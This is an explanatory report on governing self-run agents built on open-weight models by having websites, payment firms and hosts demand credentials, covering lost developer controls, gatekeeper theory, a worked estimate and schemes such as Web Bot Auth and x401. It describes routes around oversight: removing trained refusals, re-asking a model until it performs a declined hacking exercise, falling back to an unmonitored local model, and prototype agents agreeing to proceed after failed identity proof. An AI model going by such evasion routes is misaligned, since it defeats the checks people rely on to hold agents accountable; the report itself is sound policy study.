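# Enforcement through counterparties as a response to open-weight agents

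## Open-weight agents and the controls lost when weights are released

Enforcement through counterparties is a proposed way to govern AI agents that no AI company can monitor or switch off. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it carry out tasks such as browsing, buying, or writing and running code. Many agents run on a company's servers, and the company can stop them. But anyone can download a capable model, connect it to free agent software and run the agent at home. Under the proposal, the counterparties that such an agent has to deal with, such as websites, payment processors and cloud hosts, would ask it for proof of who is responsible for it and refuse to serve it if it had none.

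### Open weights

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. If the developer keeps the file private, the model is closed, and users send text to the developer's servers and get text back. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer has published the file. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests.

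Releasing a model's weights does not make it open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Licences can also restrict use. Under Kimi K3's licence, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), a company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Nothing in the model file enforces such a clause, so it works on companies that can be found and have something to lose.

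Developers and users have good reasons to want open weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several: users can keep their data private, adapt the model to a particular job, pay only for computing power, and build on a model that no provider can change or retire. Some safety research also needs direct access to the weights.

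### From model to agent

On its own, a language model only produces output such as text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus two layers of software, a scaffold and a harness. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools and to extras such as memory. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model, which then plans the next step, and the loop repeats.

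OpenClaw is a well-known example of such software. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it under another name in November 2025, and announced its current name on 30 January 2026 in a post that *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026) reproduces. It is free, and a non-profit foundation now maintains it. According to the OpenClaw website, it sorts and sends email, manages calendars, checks its user in for flights, fills in web forms and runs commands on the computer. The user gives it instructions through WhatsApp or another chat app. UNU's *the lobster in the machine* explains that it also runs in the background and wakes at intervals, so it can work while its user sleeps.

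If the user asks OpenClaw to book a flight to Lisbon, OpenClaw sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model returns text that names a tool (the web browser) and a page to open. OpenClaw opens the page and sends the contents back, and the model returns an instruction to enter the dates. This exchange repeats until the flight is booked. Because the model decides what to do and OpenClaw carries it out, the user can switch to another model without changing anything else.

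### Four controls and what a download does to them

A hosted agent is one that a company runs for its users. A self-run agent is one whose model and software the user runs on hardware they own or rent, with no AI company in between. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) explains that a company operating an AI system is well placed to oversee it because the company generally has access to all of the system's outputs and, in principle, all of its inputs. An outside service has access only to the agent's interactions with that service. An airline's website, for example, receives a booking but not the rest of the conversation.

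From that position, a company can refuse requests, monitor use, suspend accounts and withdraw the model. Each control depends on something the user's own copy lacks.

The company trains the model to decline harmful requests, and it can also run separate filters on what users send and what the model returns. The filters run on the company's servers, so they do not come with the weights, as the *Local models* page of OpenClaw's manual notes. The trained refusals do come with the weights, but the user can train the model further until it stops refusing, which AISI describes as often easy. AISI's testers did not need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It occasionally declined one of their hacking exercises, and they got past this by asking again a few times.

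A company can monitor how its model is used only if the traffic passes through its machines. When OpenClaw uses a model on the same computer, it sends each request to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself, so the request never goes over the internet. Neither the makers of the model nor the makers of the agent software see it. By default, OpenClaw sends the foundation only a daily check for new versions, which the user can turn off.

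A developer can't stop someone from running a downloaded model by suspending their account, because running it requires no account with the developer. Even if the developer bans the user from its own service, the copy on the user's disk still works.

A company that hosts a model can, as a last resort, stop serving it, which removes it for every user at once. It can also fix a weakness for everyone in an afternoon. A developer who has published weights can delete the file from its own page, but other people can keep copying and sharing it, and releasing a safer version does not change the copies already in circulation. AISI treats this loss of control as permanent. The same permanence attracts businesses to open weights, because the developer cannot change or withdraw a copy they already hold.

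### Four ways of running the same software

OpenClaw can work with almost any model, so knowing that someone runs it isn't enough to tell which controls apply. That depends on whose model OpenClaw calls and whose machines the model runs on.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who outside can monitor it or cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | The user | Nobody |
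| Open-weight model on rented hardware | The user, on a cloud host's machines | The host can shut down the machine |
| Open-weight model from an inference company | The inference company | That company, though the user can go to another |
| Closed model, called by open-source agent software | The AI company | The AI company |

Only the first two arrangements make an agent fully self-run. A hobbyist can run a modest version of the first, since NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends models for OpenClaw that fit on a home graphics card. A user who rents hardware depends on a business that can stop serving them. Chan and colleagues suggest that these compute providers could help oversee large deployments where no company operates the agent.

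An inference company runs models on its own servers and charges for access, usually by the amount of text processed. On the day of Willison's post, OpenRouter, a marketplace for these services, already offered Kimi K3 from seven providers, and Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot. Each provider can filter what its customers send and ban those it distrusts. But such a ban is much weaker than one by the maker of a closed model, because the customer can buy the same model from another provider or download it. If Moonshot stopped selling Kimi K3, the other providers could continue. Users can also choose the jurisdiction where a model runs. OpenClaw, for example, points to versions of Kimi and other Chinese models that run only on servers in a given region, such as the United States.

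In the fourth arrangement, open-source agent software runs on the user's own computer but calls a company's model, so it is easy to mistake for a self-run agent. If the software calls Claude, Anthropic's model, every step of the task passes through Anthropic. The company used this position in spring 2026, when it emailed customers that from 4 April subscriptions would no longer cover outside agent software and that users would have to pay for it separately. One customer posted the email as *Anthropic no longer allowing Claude Code subscriptions to use OpenClaw*. In May Anthropic restored support on paid plans, with a separate monthly credit, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported. Google went further. In a thread on its developer forum titled *Gemini API Access Disabled (403 ToS) After Using OpenClaw Agent*, paying customers complained that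 the company had cut them off without warning. These disputes were about pricing and terms of service, not dangerous use, but they show that the controls exist and that companies will use them.

The controls cannot stop a user from switching to another model. The manual for OpenClaw includes a sample configuration with a Claude model as first choice and a model on the user's own machine as the fallback. If the first returns an error, the software switches to the second for that turn. A task can therefore begin on a model that Anthropic monitors and continue on one that nobody monitors. The software would presumably treat an account suspension as another error, so the user would lose the better model but could keep using the agent.

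### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How much the owner loses in that switch depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which is about three months by the most recent count. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that combines many tests to find, for each open-weight model, the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The comparison leaves out models that companies have built but not released, so the lag behind the best model in existence is probably longer.

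Three months is also at the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the average lag at four months in May 2026. A US government centre that tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April placed it eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The choice of tests explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen, so public scores may understate the lag.

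For agents, the length of task a model can finish is a better measure than its exam score. Mozilla fitted data from the evaluation group METR, which rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and found open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models had advanced to tasks of eight to twelve hours, but either kind could handle shorter ones. Booking a flight takes far less than eight hours, as does much fraud.

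The gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models has drawn the most official attention, because it determines how long defenders have to prepare before an ability spreads beyond the companies' safeguards. AISI measured the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. One of its exercises is a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months before it, though the simulation had no active defenders. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure in October for its successor, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study in which GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly 1,000 dollars each, before users had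 received the fixes.

All these figures describe the strongest open-weight models, which need far more memory than a home computer has. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

### Counterparties, gatekeepers and credentials

A self-run agent can keep its reasoning on one machine, but to book a flight it has to reach the airline's website, submit a passenger's name and pay. The website and the payment company are its counterparties, meaning the people or services an agent deals with to get something done. The traveller it acts for is its principal.

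A gatekeeper is a counterparty or supplier that can refuse the agent something it needs. The airline can decline the booking, and the card issuer can decline the payment. If the agent runs on a rented server, the hosting company is also a gatekeeper, even though it has nothing to do with the flight. None of them can inspect the model or change how it behaves, but each can withhold the service it provides.

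To decide whether to do so, a gatekeeper needs information about the agent. A credential is data that an agent presents and a service can check, showing who vouches for the agent or who is responsible for it. The airline might, for instance, accept bookings only from agents that carry a signed statement linking them to a verified customer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for linking an agent, or its actions, to a legally identifiable person or organisation. This takes two steps, verifying the identity and tying it to the agent or its actions. The paper compares identity binding to a licence plate, which connects a car to a driver through a registry. As with a plate, the name need not be public. A trusted third party could hold it and disclose it only for legal action, or the credential could confirm only that some real person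 answers for the agent.

Enforcement through counterparties rests on an idea in the same paper, that limiting whom an agent can deal with also limits the harm it can do. For example, an airline can refuse to sell a seat to an agent running on someone's home computer, even though it cannot shut the agent down.

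## The argument for enforcement through counterparties, premise by premise

One airline's refusal achieves little if the agent can book with another or pass for a human customer. Enforcement through counterparties therefore depends on what services in general are able and willing to do. The idea grew out of *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposed giving an ID to every instance of an AI system, an instance being roughly one user's chat session or one running agent. The ID would hold a unique identifier and attributes such as the name of the company that runs the system or a record of past incidents. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to find the aircraft's maintenance history.

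### Why anyone would present an ID

An ID mostly benefits the people who deal with an agent, so the agent's user needs a reason to supply one. The paper suggested that services could provide that reason by making access depend on an ID. Some agents use services through plugins, software that connects an AI system to a service such as web search or a stockbroker. A provider could publish a plugin that asks for an ID, but anyone else could write one that doesn't. The provider would therefore have to restrict the service itself, for instance by capping how many requests a visitor without an ID can make in a given time. Such a cap can be loose enough for a person and still limit software. Other agents skip plugins and operate web pages the way a person does. For these, the paper suggested something like a CAPTCHA, the test a website uses to tell people from programs. Any visitor that failed would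 have to show an ID or accept a restricted service.

Governments and large companies could add pressure. A government could require banks to ask an AI system for an ID before it moves a large sum, and a corporation could avoid dealing with agents that have none. The proposed precedent is HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, which requires a site to have a certificate. No central authority forced websites to adopt it. It gradually became the norm as browsers warned visitors about sites without it and search engines and other organisations promoted it.

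In one of the paper's scenarios, a criminal sets up an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates several sub-agents to share the work. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its calls. After victims complain, the police use the IDs to trace the calls to the original agent and its user. The paper acknowledges that the criminal could avoid this by running the agents without a company in between and leaving out the IDs. It proposes that the telephone company require an ID before giving an agent access to the network.

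That demand would also affect people who have done nothing wrong. If services require IDs, people who run their own agents will need an easy way to get them, perhaps through an automated service like the one that issues free certificates to websites. Otherwise they would be locked out or have to use a company-run agent. Chan and colleagues listed this among the limitations of their scheme, but enforcement through counterparties relies on the threat of a lockout to give people who run their own agents a reason to become identifiable.

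In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues had already described providers of tools and services as "distributed enforcement mechanisms" for agents that no company operates. A bank, for example, could turn away any agent without an identifier from a trusted company. They also warned that if useful services accepted only agents from certified companies, users would feel pressure to switch to those companies, which might log their activity excessively or offer agents that work poorly in their language. A milder option was to accept agents without identifiers but consider the missing identifier when deciding how far the user is legally liable for any harm.

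Neither paper recommends a general lockout. *IDs for AI Systems* advises limited experiments in settings where an AI system can have a large effect on the world, such as by making financial transactions or contacting people. Services could slow down agents without IDs, but should still let them in. Enforcement by refusal is a stronger measure than the paper recommends. Slowing agents down would prevent less than refusing them, because a cap on calls per hour hampers an agent that phones thousands of people but not one that needs a single fraudulent transfer.

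### Which services can ask

A year later, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues considered which counterparties can require IDs. A service that deals only with agents can ask every visitor for one, but this is harder for a service that also deals with ordinary programs. Those programs have no IDs, and giving IDs to all software may be infeasible. If an airline's website turned away every program without an ID, for instance, it would lose visits from search engines and price-comparison tools.

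One way round this is an agent channel, a separate entrance through which a service handles agents. The service could attract agents with faster responses and higher limits there, while keeping limits tight at the human entrance. The authors concede that a channel could cover too few agents to be effective, and that an agent could write an ordinary program to deal with the service for it. They also thought time might be short, because agents in 2025 had a reason to use a simpler entrance while they still struggled with pages designed for people, and the authors expected that to change soon. OpenClaw already fills in web forms made for people.

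### The older theory of gatekeepers

Legal scholars had studied this kind of enforcement long before there were AI agents. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined what he termed gatekeeper liability, in which the law penalises private parties who could have disrupted misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An accountant who signs off a fraudulent client's books is an example. Kraakman set four conditions for imposing such a duty, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied to the internet:

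- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer would deter it.
- Private parties have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- The gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go.
- The law can get the gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Penalties may well fail to deter someone who misuses a self-run agent. Zittrain described online wrongdoers as hard to find and probably unable to pay damages, and an anonymous person running an agent at home could be both. The condition about alternatives is much harder to meet, as the history of file sharing suggests. The program Grokster let people trade music without a central server. After the US Supreme Court ruled against its makers in 2005, the company closed, but the copies on people's computers kept working. Only internet providers were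 then in a position to act as gatekeepers. The developer of an open-weight model has as little control over existing copies as Grokster's makers had. But people trading music needed only an internet connection and each other's computers, while an agent buying a plane ticket needs an airline.

Kraakman also distinguished gatekeepers by how much they do. A whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities, a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship, and a bouncer refuses entry on some simple ground. A service that checks credentials is a bouncer. Its costs are lower because it does not have to work out what an agent is trying to do, but it will admit an offender who has a valid credential.

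Refusals can harm innocent people too, which Kraakman counted among the drawbacks of gatekeeping. Laidlaw (2010), in *A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers*, argued that the traditional theory still gave too little attention to the rights of the people being screened, because it focused on their misconduct. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article on laws that make firms police their business partners, warns that poorly designed laws could give those firms broad, unaccountable powers. Zittrain worried that broad liability for software makers would burden smaller law-abiding developers, since large companies could afford to comply and anonymous coders could ignore the rules. Credential checks could similarly burden hobbyists who run their own agents.

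### The five premises

The argument for using counterparties against self-run agents combines the ID proposal with the gatekeeper theory. It has five premises:

1. A self-run agent can present a meaningful credential.
2. A service can recognise an agent that presents none.
3. Services may refuse such agents, and want to.
4. Enough services refuse that the agent cannot go elsewhere.
5. The harms at issue need such services.

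A credential is meaningful only if a service can check it and has reason to trust its issuer. *IDs for AI Systems* lists three attacks that a checkable ID must withstand, which are altering the ID in transit, forging it, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues thought existing techniques such as digital signatures could help against all three, but they left others to work out which issuers to trust. *VET Your Agent* (2025) objects that AI IDs were voluntary and lacked a formal threat model, meaning a precise account of the attacks they should resist. Agent cards, which describe agents to one another under Google's A2A protocol, have a more basic weakness. As *AI Identity* (2026) points out, the operator writes the card and no third party confirms it, so a malicious operator can publish anything. If self-run agents can get nothing better, a service that requires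 a meaningful credential in effect bans them.

A user who expects a refusal can leave the credential out and hope the service takes the agent for a person. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation dealing with unknown parties online cannot assume it knows whose agent it has met, or even whether it has met an agent. Judging the other side by its behaviour takes several encounters, and a hostile party can easily manipulate the evidence. Outside monitoring is unlikely to help much. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders could detect AI systems operating beyond human control, and concluded that the most reliable place to look was traffic to the few cloud companies that run the strongest models. An agent whose model runs on its user's computer sends no such traffic, so a service has to rely mainly on what it observes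 itself.

Recognising an agent changes nothing if the service is not allowed to refuse it, or would rather have the business. Some services have their own reasons to check, such as Spotify, which lost millions of dollars to a man who used fake accounts to stream artificially generated music. For others, the burden of checking may outweigh the benefit. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which a website states what agents may do there, but leaves enforcement to each site, partly because many sites, especially small ones, could not manage strong enforcement. Where services would rather not refuse agents, a law would have to make them, and Kraakman's conditions help to judge whether such a law is justified.

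Refusals also have to be widespread, because an agent needs only one suitable service that lets it in. It could use small sites that cannot afford checks, or services in countries that do not require them. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues say that an ID is useful only where the other party can recognise it, whereas tools for undoing an agent's mistakes help even if few people adopt them.

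Even if every service refused to deal with these agents, that would prevent only harm that passes through a service. A phone scam needs a telephone network, but an agent can write malicious code on its user's computer without any outside service, and a service may be needed only when someone uses the code. Training models to refuse does not reliably prevent such harm, since people have already produced thousands of open-weight text models with the safeguards disabled, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports.

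### A simple estimate

Most of these premises can hold in part, and a rough calculation shows how partial successes combine. Take all attempts to cause a certain kind of harm with self-run agents. The share that credential checks stop is

**share stopped = n × g × (1 − c) × d**

where

- *n* is the share of attempts that need a service of the gated kind, meaning a kind that could demand credentials, such as payments or telephone calls;
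- *g* is the share of those attempts that end up at a service that does demand them;
- *c* is the share of attempts arriving there that come with a valid credential anyway;
- *d* is the share of the rest that the service recognises as agents and refuses.

Each factor is a share of what remains after the previous step, so multiplying them is valid even if they influence one another. The factors will differ between harms, so fraud and hacking need separate estimates.

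Suppose that *n* is 0.6, *g* is 0.5, *c* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.5. These numbers are invented, like all the others in this example, and serve only to show the arithmetic. The share stopped is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09. Out of 1,000 attempts:

| What happens | Calculation | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt needs no service of the gated kind | 1 − n | 400 |
| It ends up at a service that asks for no credential | n × (1 − g) | 300 |
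| It passes with a valid credential | n × g × c | 120 |
| It has no credential, and the service fails to recognise the agent | n × g × (1 − c) × (1 − d) | 90 |
| The service recognises the agent and refuses it | n × g × (1 − c) × d | 90 |

The checks stop 9% of attempts, although no single factor is very low. Perfect recognition of agents would raise this to 18%. If *g*, 1 − *c* and *d* were all 0.9, the checks would still stop only 44%. Services cannot raise the figure above *n*, which is 60% here.

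Credentials may still help with the 120 attempts that pass with a valid one. If the credential leads to a real person, the police may be able to trace the offender afterwards, as in the telephone scenario, and some people may be deterred from trying. But credentials can also lead to the wrong person. Chan and colleagues note that users could lend their IDs and that attackers could misuse other people's, so they advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. Offenders may also be keener than honest users to get a credential. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite 2009 research by Edelman, which found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

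Reach is the share of a given kind of activity that meets a service that demands credentials. For the harmful attempts in the example, it is *n* × *g*, or 30%. For ordinary activity it can be much higher. If 90% of ordinary requests to agents need a service of the gated kind, and the services demanding credentials handle 80% of that business, reach is 72%. Measuring only ordinary traffic would therefore greatly overstate how much harm the checks can affect.

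Part of the difference arises because offenders switch services. If they chose services as ordinary customers do, *g* would also be 0.8. An honest user with a credential has no reason to leave a service that asks for it, but an offender without one does. If three in eight of the offenders who would have used gated services switch to others, *g* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the value in the example. It could fall much further where services are interchangeable. If nine out of ten equivalent services check credentials, an agent can easily try them in turn until it finds the tenth. Switching is harder when the harm is tied to a particular counterparty. An agent trying to empty an account at one bank gains nothing by going to another.

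The formula leaves out harmless tasks that services refuse, and there could be many of them. Suppose self-run agents carry out 100,000 tasks, of which 100 are harmful. With the numbers above, the checks stop 9 of the 100. They also apply to 72% of the 99,900 harmless tasks. If half of those tasks come from agents without a credential, and services recognise half of these agents, the services refuse about 18,000 harmless tasks. Making the credential easier to get would let more of these through, but offenders could also get it more easily, and *c* would rise.

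## What credential a self-run agent can present, and who would be shut out

The argument's first premise is that a self-run agent can present a meaningful credential. Anyone with a computer can generate a cryptographic key and sign messages with it, and a draft internet standard called Web Bot Auth describes how an agent can use such signatures to identify itself to websites. But a service can conclude very little from a signature unless someone it trusts vouches for the key's owner.

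### How Web Bot Auth works

Websites already try to identify automated visitors, mostly by User-Agent and IP address. The User-Agent is a line of text in which a program gives its name, but any program can copy another's. The IP address identifies the network connection a request comes from, but a rented server's address belongs to the cloud company, so it is a poor guide to who is using the server. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a signature instead. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which delivers and filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

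The signature relies on a key pair. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. Suppose that a traveller's self-run agent wants to look up flights on an airline's website:

1. The traveller's software generates a key pair and keeps the private key on the traveller's machine.
2. The traveller publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a standard location on a website they control.
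3. When the agent requests a page from the airline, it adds three headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request. One holds the signature, another lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and the last gives the address of the directory. The signature must cover the name of the airline's site and the address of the directory.
4. The airline's server downloads the directory over a secure connection, picks out the key that the request refers to and checks the signature. It can save the directory for later visits.

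The traveller doesn't need a domain name, because the draft also lets them publish the key on an ordinary page of someone else's site. The airline can then recognise the page's address, but it can't assume that the domain's owner vouches for the key.

No company has to approve any of this, and it works as well for an agent on a home computer as for one in a data centre. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* names Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block, as a user of the method. An engineer at Block told Cloudflare that the company had designed Goose to run locally. But each owner needs their own key. If the makers of a free agent shipped one private key with every copy, anyone who downloaded the software could extract the key and sign as any other user. The makers could instead keep the key on their own server and sign requests there, but then owners would depend on a company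 again.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at the given address signed the message. If the airline saw the same address last month, it knows it is dealing with the same party, even if the owner has since replaced the key. If the key is in a domain's standard directory, the airline also knows that the domain's operator vouches for it.

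Meunier and Major state explicitly that the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. It also does not show which model is running. An owner can abandon one address and set up another. The protocol is not designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest clients who want sites to recognise them.

This makes a blocklist nearly useless against a determined offender. If the airline bars an address, the owner can return under a new one a few minutes later. An allowlist works better because a new address gets no access until somebody adds it, but somebody has to decide which addresses belong on the list. Cloudflare has proposed registries for this purpose, which are lists of key addresses that anyone can compile and any site can import. A site that imports one learns only what the compiler checked about each address.

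### Credentials that lead to a person

To hold anyone responsible, a service needs a credential that leads from the agent to a person or organisation. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build one from OpenID Connect, the system that lets people log in to one website with an account from another, such as Google. Their scheme uses three tokens, or pieces of signed data:

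- The account provider signs a user token, which identifies the person.
- An agent token describes the agent.
- The person signs a delegation token, which states that this agent may act for them, within what limits and until when.

The delegation token refers to the other two, so a service can check that all three belong together. The traveller could log in to the account provider, register their copy of OpenClaw and sign a token that lets it buy one ticket to Lisbon for under 200 euros. The airline would check the tokens with the provider before accepting the booking.

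South and colleagues consider the scheme feasible for self-hosted agents, although their example is an organisation using its own identity system internally. How reliably a token identifies a person depends on the account it is linked to. South and colleagues would allow a link to an email account as well as to a more robust digital identity, and people can open email accounts under false names. The scheme also reduces privacy, because the provider takes part in every login and can track which services an agent uses.

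A verifiable credential avoids that tracking. It is a signed statement that the holder keeps and can show to others without involving the issuer each time. The holder can also reveal only part of it, such as their age. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) combines such credentials with decentralised identifiers. An agent creates its own identifier and records the matching public key in a ledger that several organisations run together. By itself, the identifier proves about as much as a Web Bot Auth signature, which is that the same key holder has returned. Proof of anything more has to come from credentials that others issue.

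The paper's prototype illustrates the difficulty for someone who runs an agent at home. Two organisations each gave their new agents a basic credential stating only that they were agents. Neither organisation could check the other's basic credentials, so the agents needed fuller ones from an issuer the other side already trusted. A hobbyist is in effect an organisation of one, and an airline has no reason to trust what a hobbyist signs about their own agent. The paper leaves open how to choose trustworthy issuers and under what law others could rely on them. It suggests adapting the European Union's eIDAS regulation, which provides for official lists of trusted issuers of identity credentials for people and companies.

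The prototype also left the checking to language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and smaller versions of both), which sometimes made a credential invalid by misspelling or dropping parts of it. In one run, an agent failed to prove its identity and the two agents agreed to go ahead anyway. Stronger models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but moving the procedure into ordinary code, as the authors plan to do, is the better remedy.

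The strictest of these schemes is x401, which the identity-verification company Proof launched in June 2026. It takes its name from 401, the code a web server returns when a visitor has not shown that they may enter. Buchner (2026), in *Introducing x401*, describes the exchange, which for an agent that wants to open a bank account would go as follows:

1. The agent asks the bank's server for the page where customers apply.
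2. The server answers with a proof request, which lists the facts it needs and can name the issuers it accepts.
3. The agent passes the request to a digital wallet that holds its owner's credentials, and the owner authorises the wallet to answer.
4. The agent repeats its original request with the wallet's answer attached.
5. The server checks that an accepted issuer signed the credential, that the credential is still valid and that the answer fits the request.

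The server can ask for something modest, such as evidence that the agent's owner is a person or lives in a certain country. The company Proof sells a stronger credential. Its *Verified identity for every AI agent* promises that a human verified to IAL2, a grade in the US government's identity guidelines, has authorised every transaction. To reach IAL2, a person normally has to present an identity document and pass a check that the document is their own. According to the trade publication Forkast, the agent schemes of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard do not establish who is behind the agent.

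x401 does not require that a company run the agent. Buchner says agents have no identity of their own and inherit the identity of the human who authorised them. A self-run agent whose owner has the right credential can therefore pass the same check as a hosted one, which is the best support for the first premise.

In the launch post, Buchner wrote that the server would know that a verified human had authorised the action and that the action fell within the approved limits. The specification, *x401*, guarantees less. Buchner and Agarwal make it optional to tie the proof to a particular agent or to include evidence of what the owner allowed. By default, the wallet ties its answer only to the site that asked, so the bank learns that someone with a suitable credential approved an answer to its request. To learn which software is asking, the bank has to add another check, and Buchner and Agarwal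 suggest a Web Bot Auth signature as one option.

| Credential | Who vouches | What a service can learn | What the owner of a self-run agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | Nobody, unless a trusted list includes the address | The same party is back, and perhaps its domain | A key and a web address |
| Delegation token | The account provider | Which account authorised the agent, and for what | An account with a provider the service trusts |
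| Decentralised identifier with verifiable credentials | Any issuer the service trusts | Whatever the issuer confirmed | A credential from such an issuer |
| x401 with an IAL2 check | The company that checked the person's identity | A verified person approved the answer | An identity document and a digital wallet |

### Why the credential does not certify the model

A service might also want to know which model it is dealing with, for example to make sure that nobody has trained the refusals out of it. The company behind a hosted agent can vouch for that, but the owner of a self-run agent controls both the computer and all the secret keys on the agent's side. South and colleagues let the agent token carry documentation of the system, including its capabilities and limitations. If a self-run agent's token lists Kimi K3 as the model, the service learns only that the owner claims to run Kimi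 K3.

The owner can also attach the same key to a different model at any time. Testing the agent with questions wouldn't prove which model is doing the work, because the owner could forward the questions to a genuine copy of Kimi K3 and use something else for the real tasks.

Special hardware could narrow this gap. Some server chips can produce a report of the software loaded on them, signed with a key the manufacturer built in. A service that trusts the manufacturer could then check the report without trusting the owner. But consumer graphics cards generally lack this function, and someone with the chip on their desk has more ways to attack it than someone who rents it remotely. The report would also have to cover the agent software, or the certified model could sit idle while another program sent the requests. Even a perfect report would only identify the file that was running, so the service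 would still have to judge how that model was likely to behave.

A credential can make a person answerable for a self-run agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent is safe, just as a licence plate doesn't show whether a car's brakes work.

Answerability makes a ban harder to evade. An owner barred by the airline under Web Bot Auth can come back with a new key, but someone barred by name would need another person's identity. A ban by name works only if the service asks for facts that identify the person. If it asks only whether the owner is over 18, a barred customer can return and truthfully give the same answer.

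### Lent, stolen and cheap credentials

Credentials are easy to lend under x401. An answer need not be tied to a particular agent, so a friend or a paid stranger could approve a request for someone else's agent. If the service traced the request, it would find the lender, which should deter some people from lending.

The simplest Web Bot Auth signature covers only the site's name, so anyone who obtains a copy of one request can reuse its signature for any other action on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and they also let agents sign the details of each request. If someone steals the private key itself, the owner can remove the matching public key from the directory, but sites will accept the stolen key until they next refresh their saved copies, because the protocol has no faster way to warn them.

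The main danger with x401 comes from unsigned proof requests. A malicious web page can show one to an unsuspecting person, collect their approval and pass it back as the attacker's own. Buchner and Agarwal recommend that services sign their requests. A wallet will normally answer a signed request only if it comes from a web page the service has approved.

Many offenders would find it easiest to obtain a credential honestly or under a false name. Keys are free and email accounts cost very little, so if services accepted either as sufficient, the share of harmful attempts that arrive with a valid credential (*c*) would approach 1. An identity check keeps *c* lower but burdens innocent users much more.

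### Who would be shut out

Almost anyone can meet the technical requirements of Web Bot Auth. But a key from a stranger gives a service no reason to grant access, so in practice access would depend on allowlists or identity checks. Allowlists would exclude a hobbyist whose address is not listed. Identity checks would exclude people who have no passport or whose country's documents the issuer does not accept. Others, such as a journalist using an agent to examine a company's website, could get a credential but have good reasons not to show it.

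Agents' owners would also lose anonymity. Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol reduces it, and they advise anyone whose agent should stay unidentified to use something else. They recommend that a key represent a company or a role, because one person's key can be used to track them. A company that runs agents for a million customers can follow this advice, but someone who runs a single agent for themselves can't, because every request the key signs is theirs, whatever they call it. They could use a different address for each site, but then no site could rely on the good record they built up elsewhere.

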